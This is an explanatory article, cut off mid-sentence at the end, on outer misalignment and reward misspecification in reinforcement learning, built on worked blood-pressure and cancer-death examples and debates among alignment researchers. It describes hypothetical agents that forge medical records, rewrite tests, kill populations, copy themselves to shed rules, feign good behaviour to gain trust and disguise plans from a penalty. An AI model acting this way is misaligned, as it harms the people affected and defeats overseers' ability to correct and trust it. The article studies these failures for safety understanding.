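# Outer misalignment in reinforcement learning: when the reward function is not the human goal

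## What a reward function is and what outer misalignment means

Outer misalignment is a mismatch between the objective engineers train an AI system on and the goal they built it for. It can occur in any system trained on an objective, but it is easiest to see in reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning in which a program (the agent) learns by trial and error to maximize a numerical score (the reward). Designers choose the reward as a stand-in for what they want, and sometimes it is a poor one. For example, an agent rewarded for keeping cancer deaths low could get a perfect score by killing the patients by other means.

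### How an agent learns from reward

At every step, the agent observes the state of its environment, such as its position in a maze or a patient's latest test results, and takes an action. The environment moves to a new state and returns a reward, which is a single number. Researchers model this loop as a Markov decision process, which *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines with five parts: a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, a reward function, and a discount factor $\gamma$. The designers specify what they want through the reward function $R(s,a,s')$, which assigns a number to each move from state $s$ to state $s'$ through action $a$.

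The agent's rule for choosing actions is its policy, written $\pi$. Running a policy produces a sequence of rewards $r_0, r_1, r_2, \dots$, and their total is the return. Later rewards usually count for less. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) gives the common formula,

$$G = \sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t r_t, \qquad 0 \le \gamma < 1,$$

so that with $\gamma = 0.9$ a reward of 1 that arrives ten steps from now adds only about 0.35. Most environments involve some chance, and training therefore aims at the policy with the highest *expected* return, the average over all the ways things might go.

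Reinforcement learning rests on the reward hypothesis, the assumption that a designer can express a goal as a reward, so that an agent that maximises the reward over the long run achieves the goal. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) gives the example of a maze in which the agent receives −1 at every time step. A twelve-step route to the exit returns −12 and a thirty-step route −30 (ignoring the discount), so a successful learner takes the shorter route without being told to look for it. If we added a pit three steps from the entrance, and falling into it ended the episode, the fall would return −3, which is better than any route to the exit under the same reward function.

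The usual advice to designers is to reward the goal, not the steps towards it. In chess, according to the reader's notes *Goals and Rewards*, that means +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss, with nothing for captured pieces, since an agent rewarded for captures may take pieces and lose the game. This advice is easy to follow in chess because the rules define winning and a program can check for it, but few human goals have such rules.

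Reward also carries very little information. Gureckis Lab's *intro to rl* likens it to a course grade, which shows how good an answer was but not what a better one would have been. Nothing in the learning rule refers to what the designer had in mind. One of the simplest rules, for an agent that repeatedly faces the same choice, keeps a numerical preference for each action and a running average of past rewards. When an action earns more than the average, its preference rises and the others fall. If two actions are each chosen half the time, the average reward is 4, and the learning rate is 0.1, then a reward of 6 for the first action raises its preference by 0.1 × (6 − 4) × (1 − 0.5) = 0.1 and lowers the other's by 0.1. With the standard conversion of preferences into probabilities, the agent will pick the first action about 55% of the time on its next try. The reward of 6 is the designer's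 only contribution to that update. LaCroix (2026) writes in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* that a model cannot distinguish between a proxy and the task that the proxy approximates, which is right as far as the training signal goes.

Designers write some reward functions by hand, but for language models they often train one instead. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, as *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes, people compare pairs of answers, and a second neural network, the reward model, learns to predict which answer they prefer. Its score then serves as the reward. For mathematics and programming, developers can use an automatic checker, such as a set of software tests. In all these cases, the reward is a number used in place of the goal itself.

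### Outer and inner alignment

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk et al., 2019) splits alignment into two problems. One, the outer alignment problem, is to eliminate the gap between the base objective and the goal the programmers intended. The base objective is the criterion the training process uses to select among possible systems. In reinforcement learning, this is generally the expected return. On the podcast AXRP (2021), Evan Hubinger, the paper's first author, described outer alignment more informally as aligning what you are trying to get the system to do with the loss function. The loss function is the quantity that training minimises, so it is roughly a reward with its sign reversed.

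The inner problem arises because training may produce a system that itself searches through possible plans and ranks them by some criterion. No programmer wrote this criterion, which is whatever happened to produce good performance during training. The inner alignment problem is to eliminate the gap between the learned criterion and the base objective. Hubinger and colleagues illustrate it with an agent that receives a reward of 1 for reaching a door, in mazes where every door is red. "Reach a door" and "reach something red" earn identical rewards in those mazes. In a maze with blue doors and red objects that are not doors, the agent may reliably head for the red objects.

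The 2019 definition of inner alignment covers only systems that run an internal search. Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, applies the term to any system that behaves in new circumstances as though it were optimising something other than the intended objective, regardless of how it works internally. His broader definition is easier to apply because it is often hard to tell whether a neural network is running a search.

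Two invented medical cases show the difference between outer and inner misalignment. In both, an agent sets drug doses for patients with high blood pressure, and the clinic that runs it wants those patients to live long and feel well. In the first case, which is outer misalignment, the reward is +1 for every patient whose reading at the monthly visit is below 140. The agent learns to give a heavy dose a few hours before each visit, which produces excellent readings but makes patients faint on the way home. In the second case, which is inner misalignment, suppose the reward captures everything about the patients' health that the clinic cares about. During training, though, every patient who needed the drug happened to have a red tag on the file, and the agent learned to dose red-tagged patients. When the clinic installs the agent at a second hospital, where a red tag marks an allergy, the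 agent doses patients because they have an allergy, whether or not they need the drug.

To tell the two apart, apply the reward function to the bad behaviour. Heavy doses before the visit score highly, so the fault lies in the reward, and the misalignment is outer. Dosing allergic patients scores badly under a reward that tracks their health, so the fault lies in what the agent learned. (Alex Turner disputes that the split is any help in building aligned systems, in an essay summarised in CHAI's *Inner and Outer Alignment Decompose One Hard Problem Into Two Extremely Hard Problems* (2023).)

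### How large a gap counts

The 2019 definition does not settle how far the base objective may differ from the intended goal before the two count as misaligned. Exact equality would be far too much to ask. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, write the matter down as two evaluations of one policy. $G_H(\pi)$ is the expected value of policy $\pi$ by the human objective, and $G_S(\pi)$ is its expected value by the specified criterion, for instance its expected return. If

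$$G_S(\pi) = a\,G_H(\pi) + b, \qquad a > 0,$$

with the same $a$ and $b$ for every policy, then all policies keep their ranks and the best policy by one evaluation is the best by the other. The numbers differ and nothing goes wrong.

What matters is whether the difference changes which policy comes out on top. Let $\Pi_H$ be the set of policies that people would accept. The criterion is defective when

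$$\arg\max_{\pi} G_S(\pi) \not\subseteq \Pi_H,$$

which means that at least one of the top-scoring policies is unacceptable. Some made-up figures for the blood-pressure clinic:

| Policy | Patients below 140 at the visit, out of 100 ($G_S$) | Healthy years gained per patient ($G_H$) |
|---|---|---|
| No treatment | 20 | 0 |
| Moderate daily dose | 80 | 3 |
| Heavy dose before each visit | 95 | −1 |

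The reward is a good guide for choosing between the policies in the first two rows, but it fails on the third, which is the one that training favours. A designer who compared only the first two rows would miss this failure. This is an instance of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to stop being a good measure once it becomes a target. Even a tie would make the criterion defective. If the moderate dose also brought 95 patients below 140, both treatments would receive the same reward and training could settle on either.

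Sienicki and Sienicki claim only that their condition identifies a possible defect. Permissions or other safeguards may prevent the bad policy from being carried out, and a learned policy may fall well short of the maximum. They also call the single number $G_H$ illustrative, because human purposes can involve competing values and constraints that cannot be combined into one number.

Wang and colleagues set a stricter test, under which a reward is misspecified whenever it fails to preserve the order in which the true reward (the formal stand-in for the human objective) ranks outcomes. A reward that swaps two mediocre policies but leaves the best one on top fails this test, though it passes a test that checks only the best policy. The swap matters in practice if a weak learner stalls among the mediocre policies, but not if a strong learner gets past them. Wang and colleagues also define a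 "proxy gap", the true reward minus the proxy reward. The gap alone is a poor measure of harm, since doubling every reward changes it without changing any choice.

*Clarifying Inner Alignment Terminology* (Hubinger, 2020) defines an objective as outer aligned if every model that performs optimally on it, with perfect training and unlimited data, is aligned in intent. Roughly, a model is aligned in intent if the goal one would infer from its behaviour is one that humans would not judge bad or dangerous, even if it were pursued flawlessly. Maximising the number of paperclips, for example, is not an outer aligned objective, and more data would not make it one.

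The argument for a definition based on the optimum, which no real system reaches, is that training methods keep improving. If an objective gives acceptable results only because current training is too weak to find the heavy-dose policy, it will eventually stop giving them, even if the objective stays the same. An objective that is safe at the optimum avoids this problem, although a system could still go wrong before reaching it.

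Richard Ngo, an alignment researcher, questioned the phrase "unlimited data". If it refers to the data a model has encountered, he pointed out, that data is finite, and memorising it is a sufficient strategy. A lookup table with the right answer to every past input would count as optimal, but there is no obvious sense in which it is aligned in intent. Another participant in the discussion added that if memorising models are never aligned in intent, no objective can satisfy the definition.

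Hubinger replied that the model has to be optimal on every input it is ever given, in use as well as in training. For reinforcement learning, this means following the optimal policy for the environment that the agent actually encounters. This condition rules out a table filled in during training, which would have no entry for the first new patient, but not a table that happened to cover everything the system would ever see. Nobody can confirm that a model meets the condition until the model is no longer in use. Hubinger also conceded that a reward function may not be well defined over the whole world, and that outer alignment starts to break down as a concept where it is not. The clinic's reward already has this problem, since it is unclear what it should return for a patient who moves abroad and never comes in for a reading.

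The objection applies more to the wording of the definition than to the idea behind it. An ordinary policy that any competent learner might find is enough to make the blood-pressure reward fail, without a lookup table.

### Failures that go by similar names

Outer misalignment is a property of the objective, so the clinic's reward is misaligned from the day someone writes it, before any training. Reward hacking is something a trained system does. Wang and colleagues say it occurs when optimisation shifts a model towards outputs that score highly on the proxy reward while the true reward gets worse. (Mathematicians have stricter definitions of when a reward can be hacked at all.) An agent that only tries small changes to a moderate daily dose may never discover the heavy dose before the visit, in which case it does no hacking even though its reward is misaligned. A test run without hacking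 is therefore weak evidence that the reward is sound.

Tampering is a different failure, in which the agent interferes with whatever produces or reports the reward. If the blood-pressure agent can edit patient files, it can enter 120 for everyone without treating anyone. Wang and colleagues class this as exploitation at the level of the environment, together with coding agents that rewrite the tests meant to check their work. The standard account of reinforcement learning assumes that the environment provides the reward and the agent can't control how it does so. Tampering happens when that assumption is false. Hubinger has said that he would call such a case an outer alignment failure, because the ways in which a loss function can be hacked are part of its specification. That is defensible, but it hides a practical difference. A clinic can stop the heavy doses by measuring health better,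 but to prevent forged readings it has to restrict the agent's access to the files.

Learning the wrong goal under a correct reward, as with the red tags, is often called goal misgeneralisation. Wang and colleagues list it with reward tampering and specification gaming among the "synonymous or closely related concepts" for reward hacking. It may be related, but it is not a synonym, because a reward hacker scores highly on the reward function, while an agent that doses allergic patients under a correct reward scores badly. Someone who confused the two might spend a long time trying to improve a reward that had nothing wrong with it.

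The failures can look alike from outside. If patients faint, the cause may be a bad reward, a wrongly learned goal or a faulty pump. Sienicki and Sienicki therefore insist on tracing an observed failure to specification, learning, execution or some interaction of these before blaming the objective. They add that training a system with reward does not establish that it explicitly maximises that reward once it is in use.

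### Whose objective

Every definition so far has assumed a single human goal, using phrases such as "the programmers' intended goal" or "the human objective". LaCroix borrows the economists' term *principal*, a person on whose behalf an agent acts, and points out that an AI system has many. Developers, companies, users and regulators are directly involved in the system, while the people affected by its decisions often are not. A model can be well aligned with one of these groups and misaligned with another. In the notation above, $G_H$ needs a label to identify whose evaluation it is. Collecting human feedback does not solve this problem, because the usual method fits a model to average preferences, which hides legitimate disagreement.

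His example is predictive policing, where the stated goal is to reduce crime. Nobody can observe future crime, so the model learns from records of past arrests, which measure police activity better than crime. Heavily policed districts produce more arrests, so the model sends more officers there, which leads to still more arrests. This is outer misalignment because the model's objective doesn't match the police's own stated goal. The harm also falls on residents who had no say in the objective and have the least access to anyone who could correct it.

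LaCroix concludes that complete alignment with all the relevant principals at once is an incoherent notion for sufficiently complex systems. That may be right, but not every charge of outer misalignment depends on it. An insurer, a doctor and a patient may well disagree about how much dizziness a lower risk of stroke is worth, so calling a reward function "misaligned" on that question means little until someone says with whom. But none of them wants the patient to faint on the way home, so a reward function that favored treatment causing this would be misaligned with all three.

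## The cancer-deaths example worked through with numbers

Nobody who sets up a cancer programme wants it to leave everyone dead, so the cancer example doesn't raise the question of whose goal counts. The example has several versions, which go wrong in different ways.

### Versions of the example

In Scott Alexander's *Superintelligence FAQ* (2016), people give a superintelligence, a mind far more intelligent than any human, the goal of curing cancer. They don't know how to cure it themselves, so they state only the goal and leave the system to compare possible plans. Alexander supposes that research on protein folding is very likely to cure 50% of cancers and that genetic engineering is moderately likely to cure 90%. The system weighs how much cancer a plan removes, how quickly, and how likely it is to succeed. By those criteria, the best plan is to break into a nuclear base and launch all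 the missiles. This would eliminate all cancer within a day by killing everyone, and missiles are more reliable than experimental drugs.

No way of weighting the three criteria puts medicine first, because the missiles beat both kinds of research on all of them. The weights can change only how the two kinds of research rank against each other. If "very likely" means 95% and "moderately likely" means 60%, protein folding removes 47.5% of cancers on average and genetic engineering removes 54%, but somebody who cared more about certainty could reasonably prefer protein folding. To rank medicine above the missiles, the programmers would have to add something that isn't on the list.

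Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, tells a version in which the system actually looks for a cure. In the NZ Herald's account, the system reads the medical literature, forms hypotheses, and concludes that the quickest way to a cure is to induce tumours in all of us and run trials. In *The men who made AI think it might kill us all*, Koch gives the instruction as "cure cancer as quickly as possible" and explains that the tumours let the system run its trials in parallel.

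The two versions need different fixes. Alexander's system never produces a cure, so requiring a working cure would rule out the missiles. Russell's system may well produce one. Its objective measures the result correctly but omits what happens to people along the way, so a better measure of the result would not help them.

The worry is much older than either version. King Midas wished for everything he touched to turn to gold, and he starved because it did. Russell calls this difficulty "the old King Midas problem", as Conn (2016) reports in *Artificial Intelligence and the King Midas Problem*. In 1960, the mathematician Norbert Wiener warned that we had better be sure the purpose we put into a machine is the one we really want.

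### A town of 1,000 people

This example uses invented figures for a town of 1,000 people over ten years. The agent receives −1 for every cancer death in the town's register of deaths, with no discounting, and chooses among four policies.

| Policy | Real cancer deaths | Other deaths | Alive after ten years | Recorded cancer deaths | Return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 25 | 75 | 900 | 25 | −25 |
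| Develop a cure | 10 | 76 | 914 | 10 | −10 |
| Kill everyone at once | 0 | 1,000 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Falsify the death certificates | 25 | 75 | 900 | 0 | 0 |

(Other deaths rise from 75 to 76 under the cure because it saves 15 people from cancer and one of them dies of something else before the ten years are up.)

Killing everyone and falsifying the certificates tie for first place with a return of 0, the highest possible because the reward is never positive. The cure comes third. A small change to the example would break the tie. Suppose there is a 4% chance that an auditor discovers the forgeries and restores the true count of 25. Forgery then returns −1 on average, while killing everyone still returns 0 because no auditor is left alive.

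The return depends on only one column of the table. Russell (2014) argues in *Of myths and moonshine* that when an objective depends on only some of the variables a system can affect, the system will often set the others to extreme values, and if people care about one of those, they may find the outcome highly undesirable. In the town, people care about the number alive, and one of the two winning policies reduces it to zero. The other, forgery, is an exception to Russell's "often", because it earns the same return but leaves the number alive at 900, the same as without the agent.

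### The same reward with fewer choices

Now suppose the agent can't kill anyone or alter the register. It can only do nothing, for a reward of −25, or develop a cure, for −10. It develops the cure, and 14 more people are alive at the end than if it had done nothing. The reward ranks these two policies correctly, so a designer who ran this test would see no problem with it.

As at the blood-pressure clinic, the reward function was already flawed, but the flaw shows only when the bad policies are available. Adding an option can never lower the highest available return, but it can lower the human value of the policy that earns it. Here the highest return rises from −10 to 0, while the number of survivors drops from 914 to either 900 or none.

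Alexander makes the same point about testing. An AI no more capable than a person has no better way to fight cancer than people have, so it becomes a doctor or goes into pharmaceutical research. An observer who sees this can't tell whether the AI has the right goal or has a lethal goal and no means yet of acting on it. (He adds a third possibility, that the AI is behaving well in order to gain people's trust.)

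It isn't only a matter of having an option or not having it. Suppose that forgery is impossible and that an attempt to kill everyone succeeds with probability $p$. If the attempt fails, the townspeople switch the agent off, and the decade runs its course with 25 cancer deaths. The expected return from trying is

$$-25\,(1-p),$$

which is better than the cure's −10 as soon as $p$ exceeds 0.6. An agent with a 50% chance of success therefore does medical research, and one with a 70% chance attacks the town, although they have the same reward function. If research is also a gamble, with even odds of finding the cure, its expected return falls to −17.5 and the threshold for attacking falls to 0.3. Years of good behaviour by the weaker agent would not reveal where the threshold lay.

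Designers may overlook such options because decent people don't think of them. *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*, an essay about an imaginary wish-granting device, describes someone who wants their elderly mother out of a burning building. Blowing up the building would get her out, but a human rescuer would never consider it, so "get my mother out of the building" sounds like a much safer wish than it is. Similarly, the designer of the cancer reward compares only treatments because no other options come to mind.

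### Why other deaths bring the count down

Killing everyone is the extreme case of something more ordinary, which is that any extra cause of death reduces the number of people who die of cancer. Suppose that everyone alive runs a constant yearly risk $c$ of dying of cancer and $o$ of dying of anything else. The share of people still alive after $t$ years is $e^{-(c+o)t}$. Only living people can die of cancer, so to get the share who have died of it by year $T$, we multiply the survivors at each moment by $c$ and add up:

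$$\int_0^T c\,e^{-(c+o)t}\,dt \;=\; \frac{c}{c+o}\left(1-e^{-(c+o)T}\right).$$

With $c = 0.003$, $o = 0.01$ and $T = 30$, about 7.5% of people die of cancer within thirty years. If we raise $o$ to 0.1, so that roughly one person in ten dies of something else every year, the figure drops to about 2.8%. It improves even though a living person's risk of dying of cancer is still 0.003 a year, and only about 5% of the population is alive after thirty years, compared with 68% before. To achieve the same drop by medicine alone, doctors would have to cut the yearly risk from cancer by nearly two thirds.

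The share always falls when $o$ rises, because there are then fewer survivors at every moment after the start. Real cancer risks climb with age instead of staying constant, but this doesn't change the direction of the effect, provided that the new hazard doesn't itself cause cancer, as smoking does. The formula also reproduces the first two rows of the town's table. Yearly risks of about 0.0026 from cancer and 0.0079 from other causes give 25 and 75 deaths in ten years, and if the cure brings the first risk down to about 0.00105, the result is 10 and 76. (Clinical trials that count only deaths from cancer have the same weakness if the treatment kills patients in some other way.)

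### Trying to repair the reward

One possible repair is to divide cancer deaths by the total number of years that people live. Everything in the formula then cancels except $c$, which doesn't change when $o$ rises. An agent rewarded for a low $c$ therefore gains nothing by killing people indiscriminately, but it can still gain by killing each cancer patient on the day of diagnosis. Those deaths are recorded under another cause, and the years the patients had already lived still count in the denominator.

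Other repairs change what the reward counts. Here are three of them, applied to the original four policies, on the assumption that the agent can falsify the cause of a death but can't hide the death itself:

| Policy | Minus all deaths | Patients cured | Years lived, in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | −100 | 0 | 9,490 |
| Develop a cure | −86 | 15 | 9,560 |
| Kill everyone at once | −1,000 | 0 | 0 |
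| Falsify the death certificates | −100 | 0 | 9,490 |

All three reward functions rank the cure first, so a designer who checked them against the known failures would accept all of them, but they fail on policies that aren't in the table.

**All deaths.** Counting every death works over ten years but not over an unlimited horizon. Everyone dies exactly once, so the total is the number of people alive now plus the number who will ever be born. With ten births a year, the cure leads to 1,000 deaths among the present inhabitants, another 1,000 among the people born over the next century, and more after that. Killing everyone today, or sterilising everyone and letting them live out their lives, keeps the total at 1,000.

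A discount breaks this tie in favour of sterilisation, because it reduces the penalty for distant deaths. Suppose that $\gamma = 0.97$ a year and that each of the 1,000 people lives another forty years. The penalty for their deaths falls from 1,000 to about 296, so the agent no longer has a reason to kill them. But ten births a year, each followed by a life of eighty years, would add about 29 to the penalty, so the agent still has a reason to prevent births.

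An agent that earns +1 for each patient it cures has an incentive to create patients. Once it has the cure, it can give all 1,000 people cancer, cure them and repeat, earning 1,000 each round, whereas treating only the cancers that occurred naturally earned 15 in a decade. Under the same reward, a vaccine that prevented all cancer would earn nothing. The designers could reward only cures of cancers that the agent did not cause, but then they would need a definition of "cause" without loopholes.

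Rewarding **years lived** is the best of the three, since it credits prevention as well as cure and gives the agent no reason to make anybody ill. But people shorten their lives by driving, drinking, climbing mountains and meeting people with infections. Suppose confining everyone to a safe room on a controlled diet halves the risk of death from causes other than cancer. The town's residents then live about 9,680 years in total even if the agent does no work on cancer, compared with 9,560 with the cure alone. Combining confinement with the cure gives about 9,750.

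If the total includes people born later, the agent also has a reason to produce as many of them as it can. Aliman and Kester (2019), in *Augmented Utilitarianism for AGI Safety*, discuss the corresponding problem in population ethics. Multiplying the number of people by their welfare can rank 10,000 billion people whose lives are barely acceptable above 10 billion who live very well, a result philosophers call the Repugnant Conclusion.

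A reward that measures how well people live can fail in the same way. Aliman and Kester list several goals of this kind, each with a "perverse instantiation", an outcome that fits the words of the goal but violates its intention. In one, from the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, a system with the goal of making all people happy kills everyone. "Nobody dies of cancer" and "everybody is happy" are both claims about every member of a population, and an empty population satisfies any such claim.

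A better measure of happiness doesn't solve this problem. Aliman and Kester replace happiness with flourishing, which they tie to psychologists' fuller accounts of well-being, but killing everyone still satisfies "make all people flourish". Using the sum of everyone's flourishing would solve it, because no people means no flourishing in total, but using a sum also put the 10,000 billion people ahead.

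### Cure cancer, but kill nobody

A more obvious fix is to keep the goal and forbid the method. In the town, a rule against killing removes the third policy, so the agent falsifies the death certificates instead, which the rule allows. The rule stops the agent from killing people, but it doesn't prevent any deaths from cancer.

Alexander argues that the rule would not reliably prevent the killing either. His system compares two strategies. It can obey the rule, work on medicines and have a 50% chance of curing cancer within five years, or it can reprogram itself to remove the rule, launch the missiles and be certain of ending cancer today. The second strategy is better by the system's own criteria. If the programmers add a rule against reprogramming, the system installs a copy of itself without the rules on another computer, and the copy launches the missiles. New rules don't change how the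 system ranks outcomes, so it still gains by getting around them, and it may be better at finding gaps in the rules than the programmers are at closing them.

This part of the argument works only if the rule is separate from the goal, as Alexander assumes. Suppose instead that the reward itself includes a penalty of 1,000 for each person killed, and that the system judges its plans by its current reward. It would then count the deaths that would result from deleting the penalty or building a copy of itself without it, and would reject both plans. As Alexander says elsewhere in the FAQ, a system is more likely to achieve a goal if it keeps that goal. Including the prohibition in the reward is therefore better than adding it afterwards.

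The improved rule still has a wording problem. If the system releases a deadly virus, one could argue that the virus does the killing. A stricter rule, under which the system may not *cause* any human to die, forbids too much. If a cure saves a million people, one of them will presumably go on to murder somebody, so the cure caused a death and the rule forbids it. A human judge would immediately reject both readings by using common sense, which the programmers have so far failed to write down.

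One could also give the system a less demanding goal. Alexander attributes the danger to open-ended goals, which call for as much of something as possible, rather than to goals with a clear endpoint. A forum post, *Dangerous optimisation includes variance minimisation*, questions Russell's pattern on related grounds. It accepts that extreme values are likely if a system maximises something and so pushes it to levels that would never occur naturally, but suggests that this might not hold if the variables need only reach plausible values.

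A modest target for the town would give the agent a reward of 1 if the register shows no more than ten cancer deaths, and 0 otherwise. The cure then earns the full reward, but so do mass killing and forgery, so the agent has no reason to avoid them. If the cure might leave eleven deaths, the agent has a reason to prefer killing or forgery, because they are more certain to meet the target. A modest target helps only if the designers also make drastic methods unattractive, for example by penalising large effects on the rest of the world.

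### Whether the repairs ever end

For some tasks, adding conditions to the objective eventually produces acceptable behavior. In *Human Compatible*, Russell (2019) imagines telling a self-driving car to get to the airport as fast as possible, and it drives at 180 miles per hour. If the passenger tells it to obey the speed limit, the car accelerates and brakes as hard as it can and swerves through traffic to stay at the limit. It may push other cars aside at the terminal. The passenger keeps adding conditions, and eventually the car drives roughly like a skilled human in a bit of a hurry.

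Russell attributes this good outcome to the nature of driving. Its effects are local, engineers can discover many failures in a simulator, and professional drivers can take over when needed during millions of miles of tests. There is no simulator for a highly capable system that affects the whole world, and no second attempt. In Quanta Magazine's *Artificial Intelligence Will Do What We Ask. That's a Problem* (2020), he makes the stronger claim that it is impossible to include and correctly weight all the goals, exceptions and caveats in a reward function, or even to know what the right ones are.

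The failed repairs above are weak evidence for this, because each one only counts one thing or adds one rule. A reward as simple as "minus all deaths" was unlikely to capture what people want from medicine, so its failure doesn't show whether a reward with two hundred terms, or one learned from human judgements, would also fail.

### What a thought experiment can establish

In the town example, with a reward of minus one per recorded cancer death, killing everyone scores higher than curing cancer. This result follows from arithmetic and doesn't depend on how capable AI systems are or what goes on inside them. It is enough to refute the claim that the reward expresses the goal.

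It doesn't show that any trained system would kill anyone. Killing was in the table because somebody put it there, and the agent chose it because the example stipulates an agent that takes the policy with the highest return. Alexander is careful about this too. His system goes wrong *if* the three criteria are truly its goal. Whether training produces a system with such a goal, or one that understands "cure cancer" much as a person would, is a question about real systems. (One forum reader, who asked what evidence there is for the “cure cancer goal ends up as a nuke humanity action” hypothesis, doubts the whole scenario because the two phrases lie so far apart in meaning.)

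Russell (2022), in *If We Succeed*, writes that all it takes to assure catastrophe is a highly competent machine combined with people who can't specify their preferences completely and correctly. The cancer example supports the part about people's preferences. It offers no evidence for the part about the machine, because it assumes from the start a machine that is competent enough to carry out the plan and built to pursue a fixed objective.

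Reinforcement learning would also have difficulty arriving at the massacre. In the simple learning rule described earlier, an action becomes more likely after the agent has tried it and earned more than usual. An agent can learn forgery this way, because it can forge one death certificate, collect the reward and forge another. Outside a simulation, it can't repeatedly kill everyone and learn from the results. It would have to work the plan out in advance or carry it over from something it had learned elsewhere. Forgery requires neither, so trial and error is more likely to find it, even though the two policies tied for first place.

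## Would a capable system know what was meant? Objections to the example

The cancer example describes an agent that can kill a whole town and has a goal no sensible person would hold. Many readers doubt that one agent could have both, because a mind clever enough to kill a town would surely know what people mean by "cure cancer".

### Common sense

To launch missiles from a nuclear base, a system has to predict how guards, officers and computer operators will behave. It would be strange if the same system couldn't predict that the people who wanted a cancer cure would object to the launch.

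Alexander grants in his FAQ that the superintelligence in his example can work out that people won't like its plan. But pleasing people isn't among the three criteria by which it ranks plans, so it uses its knowledge of people only to predict each plan's results.

The same thing happens in the town of 1,000. Even if the agent understands the residents perfectly and knows that they would welcome the cure and dread the massacre, the cure still returns −10 and the massacre 0. Understanding people can even make matters worse, because an agent that knows how auditors think might cut the chance that one discovers its forgeries from 4% to 1%, which raises the average return from −1 to −0.25.

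The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI, made a similar reply in its 2017 technical agenda. Matthew Barnett (2023) quotes it in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*. In MIRI's version of the cancer example, the system steals resources, builds robotic laboratories at the expense of the biosphere and kidnaps test subjects. The agenda compares the designers to natural selection, which "intended" sex to be pleasurable only for the sake of reproduction, though people can understand this perfectly well and still use contraceptives.

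The comparison with evolution has a weak point. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be* argues that natural selection could never point human motives directly at genetic fitness, whereas current AI systems grasp concepts such as helpfulness and honesty very early, which makes those concepts more likely to shape their motives. The essay accepts that a system could still understand these concepts without being motivated by them.

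So the common-sense objection is somewhat plausible as a prediction about a trained system's goals, but it doesn't defend the reward function, which gives a higher reward for killing everyone than for the cure, whatever the agent understands.

One could try to put the common sense into the reward. The forum reader who pointed out how far apart "cure cancer" and "nuke humanity" lie in meaning also suggested shrinking the reward exponentially with the distance between the meaning of the goal and the meaning of the action. If $d$ is that distance and $k$ sets how steep the penalty is, the new reward is

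$$R' = R\,e^{-kd}.$$

In the town, this fails because killing everyone earns 0, and 0 times anything is still 0, so it stays in first place. We can fix this by counting the recorded cancer deaths avoided, compared with the 25 that occur if the agent does nothing. The cure then earns 15, and killing everyone and forgery earn 25 each. Take $k = 1$ and some invented distances: 0.2 for the cure, 2 for killing everyone, and 0.4 for forgery, described as "correct the death certificates". The cure then scores 12.3, killing everyone 3.4 and forgery 16.8.

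The penalty rules out the massacre. A steeper penalty, with $k = 3$, also rules out forgery, since the cure then scores 8.2 and forgery 7.5. But the distance depends on how the action is described. If the agent writes the description and calls its forgery "treating patients", the distance drops to 0.2 and forgery scores 13.7. The penalty is useful against plans that sound bad, but it gives an agent with any control over the descriptions a reason to disguise such plans.

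The psychologist Steven Pinker relies instead on the designers' common sense. In *A response from Steve Pinker to Salon's hit piece on Enlightenment Now*, Pinker (2019) accuses Russell of a "two-step" in which Russell imagines an outlandish technology without obvious safeguards, then points out that we must have safeguards. Pinker agrees that a system designed only to make paperclips, with no regard for people, might wreak havoc, but he says this is why nobody would ever build one.

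Pinker and Russell therefore agree about what such a machine might do but disagree about whether its builders would notice the fault in time. Pinker is surely right about the crude reward, since no health department would give an agent −1 per recorded cancer death and access to missiles. But the reward for years lived ranked all four of the town's policies sensibly, and nobody would notice that it favors locking healthy people in safe rooms until somebody thought of that policy.

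Designers may also find it hard to notice the literal meaning of a reward function they have written. An engineer who reads "minus one per cancer death" will probably take it as shorthand for fighting cancer, because a colleague would mean that. People are so used to inferring the goal behind a phrase that they can miss the difference between the two. Pinker is confident and Russell is worried, but finding out how often designers miss it requires empirical evidence.

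### Instructions in plain words

A language model asked today how to reduce cancer deaths in a small town will suggest screening and vaccination, not missiles. In his 2023 post, Barnett argues that MIRI's researchers should take this as evidence against part of their case. He was writing about GPT-4, and later models are better at following what people mean.

His claim is about producing an explicit function that programmers can use to judge how good an outcome is, roughly as reliably as an ordinary person could. This task lies between understanding human values and caring about them. He doesn't say that MIRI expected AI systems to misunderstand human values, or that GPT-4 cares about them. A system that only understands human values might lie about them or stay silent, whereas a function returns an answer whenever someone calls it, and programmers could in principle connect it to a system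 that maximises its output.

Barnett collects passages in which MIRI's researchers treated this task as difficult. Nate Soares, one of them, wrote in 2016 that safely extracting preferences from a model of a human "would be no easy task". In a 2017 talk, he compared AI to the enchanted broom in the film *Fantasia*, which floods the room because Mickey Mouse gave it an objective that left out most of what he cares about. GPT-4, by contrast, usually does what the user intends and gives reasonable answers to ethical questions. Barnett concludes that the complexity of human values is a reason to let AI systems learn those values instead of writing them out by hand, but is little evidence about whether alignment is hard.

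Suppose we describe each policy for the town to a good language model and use its mark out of 100 as the reward. The model would presumably give the cure the highest mark and give very low marks to killing everyone and forging certificates. It would also mark down infecting people in order to cure them and confining healthy adults for life. Each hand-written repair failed on some policy that any sensible person would have rejected, and the model would give those policies low marks too.

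Some of the replies to Barnett said that the argument had always been about getting an AI to care, not to understand. The passages he quotes support his side better than theirs. The slogan "the genie knows but doesn't care" comes from an essay by Rob Bensinger, also of MIRI, and Barnett reads it as a warning about a system that cares too much about the function its programmers gave it, which is a worry about specification. Bensinger has also acknowledged that he and MIRI's co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky didn't expect AI to be this good at language so early.

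Soares made a better reply in the discussion. He wrote that the hard part was always to identify concepts that stay worth pursuing when something optimises for them very strongly, not to know what to do when a friend is in labour and the car has a flat tyre. He doubts that ordinary people can identify such concepts directly either. Another participant observed that a program could just as easily dial a random phone number and ask whoever answered what is good. The stranger would have plenty of common sense, but nobody would think this had largely solved the alignment problem.

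A small calculation shows why strong optimisation makes a difference. Suppose the language-model judge makes a serious mistake on one bad plan in a thousand and rates it above every good plan, and suppose that these mistakes are independent. An agent that considers ten bad plans has about a 1% chance of coming across a mistake:

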